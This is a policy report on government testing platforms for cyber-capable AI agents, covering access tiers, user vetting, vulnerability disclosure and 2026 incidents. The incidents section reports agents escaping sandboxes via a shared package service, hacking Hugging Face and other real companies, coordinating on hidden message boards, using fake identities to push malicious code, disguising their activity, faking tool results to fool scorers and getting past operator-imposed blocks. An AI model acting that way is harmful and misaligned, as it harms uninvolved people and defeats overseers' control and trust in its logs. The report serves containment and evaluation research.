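Even white-box access can go through a controlled interface, so a government should probably accept a copy of the weights only when the developer must not see the test, as when it runs on a classified range.

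Charnock and colleagues combine the depths with the amount of information and time that evaluators get:

| Access level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes, or when release depends on the result |

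They think developers can reach AL2 today, because companies can manage the risks with safeguards that other industries use for audits, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and separation of duties. This judgement is reasonable but untested, and it rests on published documents and analogies. It also mostly concerns what people might leak or misuse. With a cyber-capable agent, the operator also has to consider the agent's own actions, which become more dangerous when fine-tuning removes its refusals. The operator should therefore strengthen containment before deepening access.

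The length of access matters as much as its depth. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The American order's 30 days come to about 21 working days, which would meet the European standard if evaluators got all of them. A week is enough to repeat runs on a finished range, but far too short to build a new range for an unexpected ability.

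### How developers vet users of their cyber models

Anthropic and OpenAI already give selected outsiders models with reduced safeguards, and publish their conditions. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two, called Blue and Red.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main conditions | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check; extra login security for organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities |
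| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of experience, background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound traffic | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | As above, plus an in-depth review with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Blue | Adults, companies, governments | For individuals: identity check, paid plan, physical security key | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
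| OpenAI, Red | Approved organisations | Review of the organisation and its intended use; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Advanced authorised assessments, vulnerability research |

To qualify for Anthropic's middle tier, a penetration testing firm, which clients pay to attack their systems, needs one strong credential, such as full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams or recent credit for a vulnerability in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates and evidence of recent client work. A company's in-house attack team must show that the company runs a serious security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

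Both companies restrict what users can pass on. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users from giving their customers access. Anthropic requires separate approval for client work. It approves managed services in which the client receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output.

The checks have limits. Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they have its security controls in place, which is weaker than an inspection. OpenAI had to remove some individuals from Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and asked them to apply again. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* raises a more basic objection to leaving these choices to companies, arguing that a company with finite staff and expertise will miss things, and that people who had no say will bear the consequences when the flaw is in a hospital's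 software.

A government could answer that objection by making the choices itself, but the companies have so far been more open about their criteria than the American government has been about its trusted partners.

### A tiered scheme for a public platform

The developers' programmes mostly deal with people who run an agent on their own systems. On a testing platform the operator controls the environment, so a user can benefit from a test without controlling the agent. The operator can therefore admit more people with less risk.

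The lowest tier could work like Anthropic's managed services. A hospital or a university team would propose a test, the operator's staff would run it, and the user would receive a reviewed report. The operator would check who the user is and whether they have the right to test a copy of the network. In the middle tier, security firms and experienced researchers who had passed background checks would direct an agent themselves in an environment of their own. The highest tier would allow reduced safeguards and grey-box access or deeper. Only government evaluators, cleared staff of public research centres, and developers testing their own models would normally need it. An allied government could use any of the three tiers, depending on its agreements with the host and the developer.

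Approval should cover a particular piece of work. The user would submit a plan that names the model, the range, the permitted actions and an end date, and would need new approval to change any of them. OpenAI applies this idea on a small scale by keeping reduced refusals off until an approved user turns them on for a request.

Each user should have a separate copy of the range, with its own storage and credentials, and the operator should destroy that copy after use. Otherwise one user's agent could find another user's network plans. The operator has to log what both users and agents do, and control who can read the logs. A developer won't want a security firm to see its model's raw reasoning, and a bank won't want a developer's staff to see the weaknesses in its network.

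Access should expire automatically, and the operator should be able to suspend it at once. Anthropic enforces user limits effectively on its developer console, where an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within it. Anthropic also reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion. A public platform, however, should give reasons after suspending a user and let someone outside the operating team hear an appeal.

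### An unknown flaw in widely used software

A completed run produces scores, logs and attack code, and sometimes reveals a previously unknown weakness in the model's safeguards. The developer needs to hear about that weakness quickly and privately. Attack code should stay on the platform unless someone needs it to fix a flaw. It is harder to decide how to handle a flaw in other people's software.

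Suppose an agent on a British government platform attacks a range that includes a popular open-source file server. It gets in through a flaw that nobody planted or knew about. The harness may record the step as complete, so a person has to notice that the agent took an unexpected route. The operator then repeats the attack on a clean copy, checks that the flaw isn't already in a public catalogue and restricts access to the log.

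AI-discovered vulnerabilities are becoming common. Through most of 2025, reported cases numbered in the single or double digits, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects. Its models had produced 37,966 candidates for outside review. Security firms had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Human review is the bottleneck, and a testing platform would need to budget for it.

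The normal next step is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maintainers privately, gives them time to fix the flaw and then publishes the details. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out a timetable for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. If the operator followed it for a critical flaw, it would send the maintainers a report that a person had checked, with a suggested fix if possible. If they didn't reply within 15 days, the operator would turn to an outside coordinator, which passes reports between finders and software makers. It would share details with defenders after 30 days or when a patch came out, whichever was sooner. Maintainers who were making progress could get 14 more days. If a patch came out on day 20, the full technical details would normally follow around day 50, to give users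 time to install it. If attackers were already using the flaw, the 30-day deadline would be cut to 7 days.

Anthropic's previous deadline was 90 days. A shorter one makes sense if attackers with similar models will soon find the same flaws, but maintainers may not be able to patch them in time. Only 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, about 12%, had a patch that Anthropic knew of. Some of the reports were recent and others may have been false alarms, so the share patched should eventually be higher. Strict deadlines could still make many unpatched flaws public.

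OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline for publishing a flaw. OpenAI normally waits for the maintainers' consent, but it may publish without it if they don't respond or if attackers are using the flaw. It may also tell CISA or national incident response teams without the maintainers' consent. This policy is easier on volunteer maintainers than a fixed deadline would be, but it gives users less assurance that they will hear about a flaw.

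Both policies cover what the companies themselves find. A government platform needs its own policy. Before the first run, the host should decide who will report any findings, because the operator, the developer and the user may all have a copy of the log.

#### Whether the state may keep the flaw secret

In Britain, GCHQ may under certain conditions keep a vulnerability for intelligence work instead of disclosing it. It decides through a procedure called the Equities Process. *The Equities Process*, published by IPCO, the office of the commissioner who oversees the intelligence agencies, defines an equity as a vulnerability known to GCHQ. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, though AISI is not, so if AISI asked the NCSC for help with the file server, the flaw would seem to fall under the process.

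According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, the starting position is that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest. A technical panel from the intelligence agencies considers the flaw, and an Equity Board that can include other departments also takes part. A senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, chairs the board and answers to the NCSC's chief executive. Tech Monitor reported that keeping a flaw secret requires what GCHQ calls "a clear and overriding national security benefit". The commissioner's office inspects the process, though in 2019 it did so without a statutory basis.

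The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* objected on behalf of technology companies that almost everyone who decides whether to disclose a vulnerability comes from the intelligence agencies. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* quotes the NCSC's counterargument that if it were separate from GCHQ, the rest of the intelligence community would still look for vulnerabilities, and the NCSC would have less say over them. That is a good reason to include defenders in the decision, but it doesn't explain why hospitals or software companies aren't guaranteed a part in it.

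The United States has a similar procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter names the government bodies that take part. The US made the process public in November 2017, a year before Britain published its own, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*. Robert Hannigan, a former head of GCHQ, told The Cipher Brief that the default in both countries has always been public safety and cybersecurity.

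Executive Order 14409 adds a clearinghouse through which the Treasury, the NSA and CISA work with companies to find and confirm vulnerabilities and distribute patches. The order doesn't mention the equities process. If the NSA found the file server flaw during a model test, the order would not settle whether it went to the clearinghouse at once or officials first considered keeping it secret.

The host of a testing platform should promise to disclose the flaws found in testing, and make exceptions rare and subject to outside review. Keeping a flaw secret is useful only until someone else finds it, and anyone with a similar model might. Schneier notes that the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models, although it is easier to find a flaw once someone has announced it. The platform also depends on people bringing their software and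 networks to it, and they would have good reason to stay away if the state might keep what it learned, especially since its agencies have offensive interests and a store of unreported flaws would attract thieves.

### Secret tests and published results

Keeping a test secret prevents attackers from obtaining it and developers from training for it. Publishing run logs can also reveal a developer's trade secrets, and publishing a threshold, such as the classified American one, might let a developer aim just below it.

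Outsiders can't judge a test they haven't seen. AISI disclosed the shortcomings of its Zero Energy test, so readers can allow for them. If a test is secret, only the people who ran it can allow for its shortcomings, and they might not notice them. CSIS supports the 30-day American review but wants it to be as transparent as possible, partly so that developers can predict how reviewers will treat them.

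Publishing a threshold is easier to justify than publishing a test. Officials could describe the kind of attack that would put a model over the threshold without releasing the network they use to test it. A developer might still aim to stay below the threshold, but if it is set correctly, the resulting model would be less dangerous. A stronger objection is that a developer might train its model to score badly without making it less capable. Officials can counter this with secret tests and deeper access to the model, while keeping the threshold public.

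Secrecy can also be temporary. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws. According to Tech Brew, partners at first asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later loosened so that important findings could reach more defenders. Similarly, once a range no longer separates the strongest models, its operator could publish much of the design for researchers to examine. The operator would have to leave out any part copied from a real network.

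Until then, the operator can publish a hash of a secret document, a short string calculated from its text, to prove that it hasn't altered the document. Anyone who later receives the document can repeat the calculation and see whether the strings match. Anthropic does this with its list of unpublished vulnerabilities. An operator could do the same with its scoring rules and threshold before it tests a model. It should add random text to the document before calculating the hash, since otherwise outsiders could guess a simple threshold and check the guess against the hash.

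A public list also lets outsiders see when an organisation is late to publish its findings. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck used Anthropic's list to point out that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication. But a matching hash shows only that the operator followed its own rules. Someone independent has to see the test itself to judge whether those rules were good, so a secret test needs at least a few cleared outsiders who can examine it and publish their overall verdict.

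## How AI agents got beyond their tests in 2026

Between April and October 2026, AI agents under test attacked real companies, websites and people on several occasions. Some operators had deliberately given the agents internet access, and others had unknowingly left a connection open. In the most serious case, agents at OpenAI broke through the boundary that was meant to keep them offline. These differences matter to platform designers because a stronger boundary would not have helped an operator who had left a connection open.

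An action is unsanctioned if the operator neither instructed nor permitted it. An unsanctioned action is also a sandbox escape if the agent gets past the technical boundary of its sandbox. An agent that uses a connection someone left open hasn't escaped. Journalists often blur this distinction. For example, SiliconANGLE wrote that Anthropic's models had found a way to exit an isolated sandbox, but Anthropic says the way out was open.

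### Internet access that the operator had granted

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs using seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and because a human attacker would have it. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), both choices were common practice in such tests. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems, and no agent tried to break out of them.

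In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 came from a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. 9 in 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way.

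That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

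AISI found no resulting harm, although some of the actions had a limited effect outside the test. It admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were careful. The maintainer was careful, and so was a member of the public who became suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. A less careful maintainer might have passed the code on to all the project's users.

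AISI had assumed the agents would use the connection only to fetch what they needed. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions hadn't clearly been necessary for models with safety training. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

In a number of runs, a faulty prompt contributed by giving the agent the false impression that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more "creative" and transgressive methods. But in some other runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly and still acted against outsiders, so fixing the prompts would not have been enough.

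AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, three days after it began, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. Nothing had been monitoring the evaluation itself for this kind of behaviour.

It is unclear whether the agent understood what it was doing. A passage from AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), calls the targets "what were, in practice, real people and organisations" but leaves open how far the model recognised them as such. Knowing this would help to predict whether the model would do the same outside a test. It matters less to a platform's host, because the maintainer was a real person whether or not the agent knew it.

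### Internet access left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its old test logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude, its family of models, could have obtained internet access. In six of these runs, a model had broken into real systems, affecting a total of three organisations.

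All six runs took place in or interacted with the test environment of Irregular, the Israeli contractor. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise with a fictional target. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the misconfiguration.

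One fictional company happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and attacked it instead. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three cases.

In another exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. It put a lot of effort into getting an account there, and at one point tried to obtain money for a phone number. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One was a scanner at a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.

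In the last of the three cases, an internal research model couldn't reach its intended target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and compromised a real company's application.

Anthropic reports that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not find or exploit any complex vulnerabilities. A platform can therefore endanger outsiders well before it hosts a model that can break out of a good sandbox.

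The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before anyone noticed. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified all three cases by the next day. The two victims it managed to reach had not detected anything themselves.

The operators' main mistake was to assume the isolation worked without testing it. The prompt made matters worse by telling the model it had no internet access. A model told this has some reason to treat whatever it can reach as part of the exercise, especially since designers fill their ranges with realistic details. An operator who tells a model this needs to be certain that it's true. Anthropic also thinks the model probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope.

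#### One contractor, several developers

Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found a fourth case. The same partner built the evaluations in all four cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the cases more to the supply chain for evaluations than to four separate model failures.

Other developers had similar cases. *Meta AI Agent Hacked Company During Security Test* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in early August Meta was investigating how one of its models had hacked another company during a test. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) says Irregular was testing models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta when some of its simulated networks turned out to be connected to the real internet. Centers, who writes for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, also relays a complaint that Irregular's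 account of the damage was "marketing spin". *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 4 August, the day AISI published its findings, a second testing organisation disclosed further cases from July involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

If one contractor's setup was at fault, these cases are not independent failures, and they are weak evidence of how well each developer isolates its own tests. They show how one error can affect several developers that rely on the same contractor. A government that hired that contractor could be exposed to the same error, so it would need to check the isolation itself.

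#### Signs that a target was real

The three Claude models in Anthropic's first review reacted in different ways when they came across evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it was in a real system, but it didn't stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, and wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package there would be "NOT okay". It then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the environment. It never reconsidered, even when outside machines began installing the package.

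The internal research model, the newest of the three, also treated its targets as simulated for most of the run. Later it noticed that the machine it had compromised had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped without being told to.

Anthropic sees a possible pattern of newer models behaving better, but cautions that these were isolated incidents in different scenarios. That caution is justified because each model was in only one scenario, and even the newest had already broken into a company before it stopped. OpenAI's incident is also evidence against the pattern, since a new internal model was responsible for most of it. Even if the pattern is real, operators can't rely on a model to notice their mistakes.

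### A boundary that the agents broke

OpenAI intended its agents to work offline and separately when it ran ExploitGym in July 2026. ExploitGym is a set of tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access and could get software packages only through an internal service, which OpenAI hosted so that the agents wouldn't have to contact public sites.

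That service was the weak point because all the agents shared it and it had a connection to the outside. The agents first used it to leave messages for each other, then exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. The service was part of the boundary and the agents could attack it, but OpenAI had treated it as a safe, narrow channel.

Between 10 and 13 July, the agents used login details that other people had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break into the company. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They also copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. In the process, they took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used an account at another, unnamed company to store files.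 Separately, they gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

#### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made this public the next day in a post that it has since updated with its findings (OpenAI, 2026). The company might have taken longer to make the connection if the agents had not also acted inside its own systems.

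There had been warnings for more than two months. On 8 May an agent in a training run tried to attack the package service because its task needed files that it couldn't reach. By 26 May agents had used the service to get online, and around that time an internal team saw an agent doing so. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised them that they didn't need to stop it. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic brought the service down, and responders then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were online again the next day.

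Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner. It adds that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet see how significant the messages between the agents were.

The delay may also have affected the main model involved, which OpenAI trained during the weeks when agents had the unintended message board and internet access. OpenAI later reviewed the training logs and found that the model had received rewards for some forms of cheating and for probing its surroundings, and that both became more common as training went on. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded this was as much a failure of alignment as of security, meaning that the model's own tendencies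 were partly to blame.

#### What METR found

OpenAI let three outsiders spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them found the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents acted as coordinators and assigned work to others. Some risked ruining their own task by running experiments to learn something useful to the group.

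The agents' instructions were stricter than those in Anthropic's and AISI's tests. Each agent was allowed to attack its target only through one specified flaw and was warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. According to METR, agents realised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they expected the results to help the group. At least one agent refused. The LessWrong edition of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes its reasoning, in which it called the activity malicious.

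These agents had strong reasons to look for a way around the rules, because many of their tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. METR cites an estimate from ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be attacked in the intended way. A test platform could reduce this incentive by checking that each task is solvable before giving it to an agent. AISI's experience suggests that this would help but wouldn't remove the problem.

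About 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed contained tool results that an agent had faked. The examples METR found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' stated aim in them was to fool the automatic scorer rather than human reviewers. Even so, evaluators rely on transcripts to find out what happened, so a platform needs to keep its logs where agents can't alter them.

#### Disagreements about the attack

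OpenAI and METR give different motives for the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI's scorer worked. Many of them were already confident that their task was impossible and had found a way to produce the expected answer without doing it, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. If METR is right, keeping the solutions away from Hugging Face would have done little to prevent the attack.

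People who studied the agents also describe their conduct differently. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, which is compatible with Carreira's description because an agent can break into a company while taking care not to cause damage.

Others question how independent the investigation was. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. METR says the period formally began on 26 June, but nearly everything it reviewed was from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the May warnings, OpenAI's response or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although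 METR says the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. A commenter on LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and argued that the law should require companies to submit to investigation after serious incidents.

METR also acknowledges that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, because the transcripts were too long for people to read. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but aren't confident they would have noticed. The totals for agents and messages are probably about right, because they could be checked against the board's files, but the account of the agents' motives is less certain.

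### Tests in October that reached Epoch AI's website

Such incidents continued after the summer's disclosures. In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs tested whether agents given an impossible task would do something unauthorised. It asked them to retrieve the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. According to Trajectory Labs, the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* notes that Epoch AI did not independently verify this.

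On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website for administrator passwords and private test logs. Epoch AI noticed and set up a decoy and a channel for the agents to message its staff. In three hours it received 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages, some from agents posing as its employees. Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened when it reread the transcripts, and told Epoch AI the next morning.

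The two organisations then agreed to move the tests to a local copy of the website. On 23 October some agents worked out that they were on a copy and found their way back to the real site. Blocks meant to stop them failed more than once. Epoch AI agreed to take part in further experiments from 26 October, in which the agents had internet access, and its site received over 65,000 more requests to the decoy. The agents had at first attacked a site they could already reach, but later got past barriers their operator put up in response.

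Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs admitted shortcomings in its procedures, including running experiments without consent, and suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026).

These tests are weak evidence of what agents do unprompted, because the operator deliberately gave them an impossible goal and kept urging them on. They are better evidence about containment, because the operator's improvised barriers failed even though it knew by then what the agents were trying to do. The safeguards built into the model's programming interface were also on. AISI and Anthropic both stress that they had removed safeguards before their own incidents, and Anthropic adds that the ones on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. That may be true, but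 the October tests suggest that an operator shouldn't assume every developer's safeguards would do so.

### The incidents by cause

| Cause | Test | Scale | First to notice | Known harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access granted on purpose | AISI, 25–28 July | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | AISI's security team | None found | AISI |
| Access left open by mistake | Anthropic and Irregular, from April | 3 organisations breached in 6 of 141,006 runs; a fourth case found later | Anthropic, in a review of old logs | Stolen credentials, access to production data, malicious package run on 15 systems | Anthropic, The Next Web |
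| Probably access left open | Meta, disclosed in August | 1 company hacked | Not stated | Under investigation in August | Ticong, Centers |
| Boundary broken by the agents | OpenAI, July | About 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 in the attack | Hugging Face | Code run on 41 production workers, 4 private repositories copied, credentials taken | OpenAI, METR |
| Access to a live site, then boundaries broken | Trajectory Labs, October | About 40 agents on the first day | Epoch AI | No private data accessed | Epoch AI, TecnoAndroid |

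These cases can't be used to calculate how often agents get beyond their tests. AISI's figure is about 1 run in 12 and Anthropic's about 1 in 23,500, but they counted different things. AISI counted any action outside the test's scope, including failed attempts, in runs that all had internet access, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins among runs in which the model could have got online. METR has documented 44 incidents with agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but its list also includes agents that faked results or acted against their users' intentions.

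Most of the details come from the organisations whose tests went wrong. These organisations deserve some credit for publishing them, but they also chose what to look for and how to describe what they found. Anthropic, for example, says its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The open connection and the false prompt support that view, but the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised a real system and kept attacking it do not.

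Outsiders have found cases that the developers had not announced. The research group Transluce reported that agents tried and failed to hack Canada's national archive in May and June. Canada saw no sign of a breach, and OpenAI was reviewing the report (Constantin, 2026, *AI agents made failed hacking attempts on Canada’s national archive*). Other researchers found messages between AI agents on a German wiki and linked them to OpenAI. SiliconANGLE reports that a moderator had found the messages in June and started deleting them, and that the agents responded by creating backup pages. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists further attacks on a gym booking website and an Australian government healthcare site. It isn't clear that all of these cases began in tests of cyber capabilities, so they don't belong in the table.

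There are probably other cases that nobody has found. Anthropic found its own cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and by then the earliest was three months old. Smaller testing companies and academic groups may not have kept the logs needed for such a search.

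## Whether test environments should connect to the internet

AISI's technical report on its July 2026 tests, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, calls the agents' internet access a "deliberate part" of the testing. The argument for connecting a test runs as follows:

- Real attackers have the internet.
- An agent without it may score lower than the same agent would in an attacker's hands.
- A developer or government that trusts the lower score might release, or fail to object to, a model that is more dangerous than it looks.
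- So evaluators should connect their tests.

Attackers use the internet to download tools, read documentation and look up known flaws. They also use it to study the people they want to deceive and to attack suppliers as a way to reach the suppliers' customers. An operator can copy tools and documents into the test environment beforehand without affecting anyone. Studying targets and attacking suppliers involve real people or their systems. When an AISI agent tried to get malicious code into a public project, the test was realistic in the sense that some real attackers do the same. But the people and systems that are hardest to copy are largely ones an operator has no right to experiment on.

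It is harder to say how much lower an agent scores without a connection. AISI's two big exercises of 2026 don't measure the difference, because all the July runs had internet access and none of the December runs on Zero Energy did. An evaluator would have to run the same models on the same range with and without internet access. A safer experiment would compare a bare range with one that contains stored copies of public tools.

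Indirect evidence suggests that tools matter a lot. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. With better software around the model, the figure rose to 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The improvement came from the software, not from internet access, and the model is now very old. But it suggests that an agent that can't install what it needs could score far below its real ability. However, the GPT-6 models solved Zero Energy offline, so the strongest models can manage without a connection on at least one hard range.

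Internet access can also inflate an agent's score. The agent may find a published solution to its task, or look for information about the test in someone else's systems, as OpenAI's agents did. The evaluator then has to work out whether the agent solved the task or looked up the answer.

An underestimate of a model's abilities could contribute to an unsafe release. However, Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can only establish a lower bound on what a model can do. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may also have it if the evaluator didn't find the right way to bring it out. Because this applies to connected tests too, whoever decides on a release has to leave a margin for undiscovered abilities anyway, and can make it wider when the test was offline.

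### The people outside the test

Connected tests put people at risk who never agreed to take part, even if such tests measure ability better. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, argues that evaluators aren't entitled to experiment on other people's infrastructure, or to contact people who don't know about the test, just to make it realistic. Penetration testers already accept this rule, since they need authorisation before attacking a system.

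Everyone benefits when evaluators discover a dangerous model, and criminals will attack the same companies anyway, but neither fact justifies testing on those companies without their consent. The same reasoning would excuse a security firm that broke into a hospital without asking. Evaluators can ask for consent, and Epoch AI agreed to take part in further experiments in October, once it knew about them. But its consent covered only its own website, and an agent with open internet access can also reach sites whose owners haven't agreed.

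In August 2026, developers and security firms debated whether to connect test environments to the internet. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), technology companies had isolated their sandboxes for a generation, and connecting them would be a major shift. Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, said evaluators have to get a model as close as possible to the threat they are testing. He and others suggested that certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Lahav has a commercial interest in the matter, and his company's misconfigured environments led to several of the incidents. But the proposal is only for controlled access, which a short list of permitted sites could provide.

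Federico Charosky, who founded the Scottish security firm Quorum Cyber, thought it was too late to go back, because developers were already testing models on the internet "intentionally or not, and the damage is done". That describes the summer fairly, but it doesn't justify more damage. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security company SentinelOne, warned that these models may have victims nobody knows about. If so, connected tests have done more harm than the known incidents show.

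Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers whose models had misbehaved at AISI, emphasised the unusual conditions. In eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, Anthropic points out that the prompts set no specific restrictions on how agents could use the internet, and OpenAI says that the conditions do not reflect ordinary use. Both statements are about what the public should expect from released models, not whether tests should be connected to the internet. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praises AISI's openness but asks why it was running connected tests four days after OpenAI's disclosure without better monitoring and internet controls. AISI largely conceded this point when it admitted that it had been slow to reconsider the risk.

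### Between isolation and open access

An operator doesn't have to choose between a sealed room and the open internet.

| Arrangement | What it can measure | What it misses | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full physical isolation, with no network link to the outside | Skill against a copied or invented network, including a classified one | Anything that needs new tools, live cloud services or people | Theft of weights or data; mistakes when staff carry files in and out |
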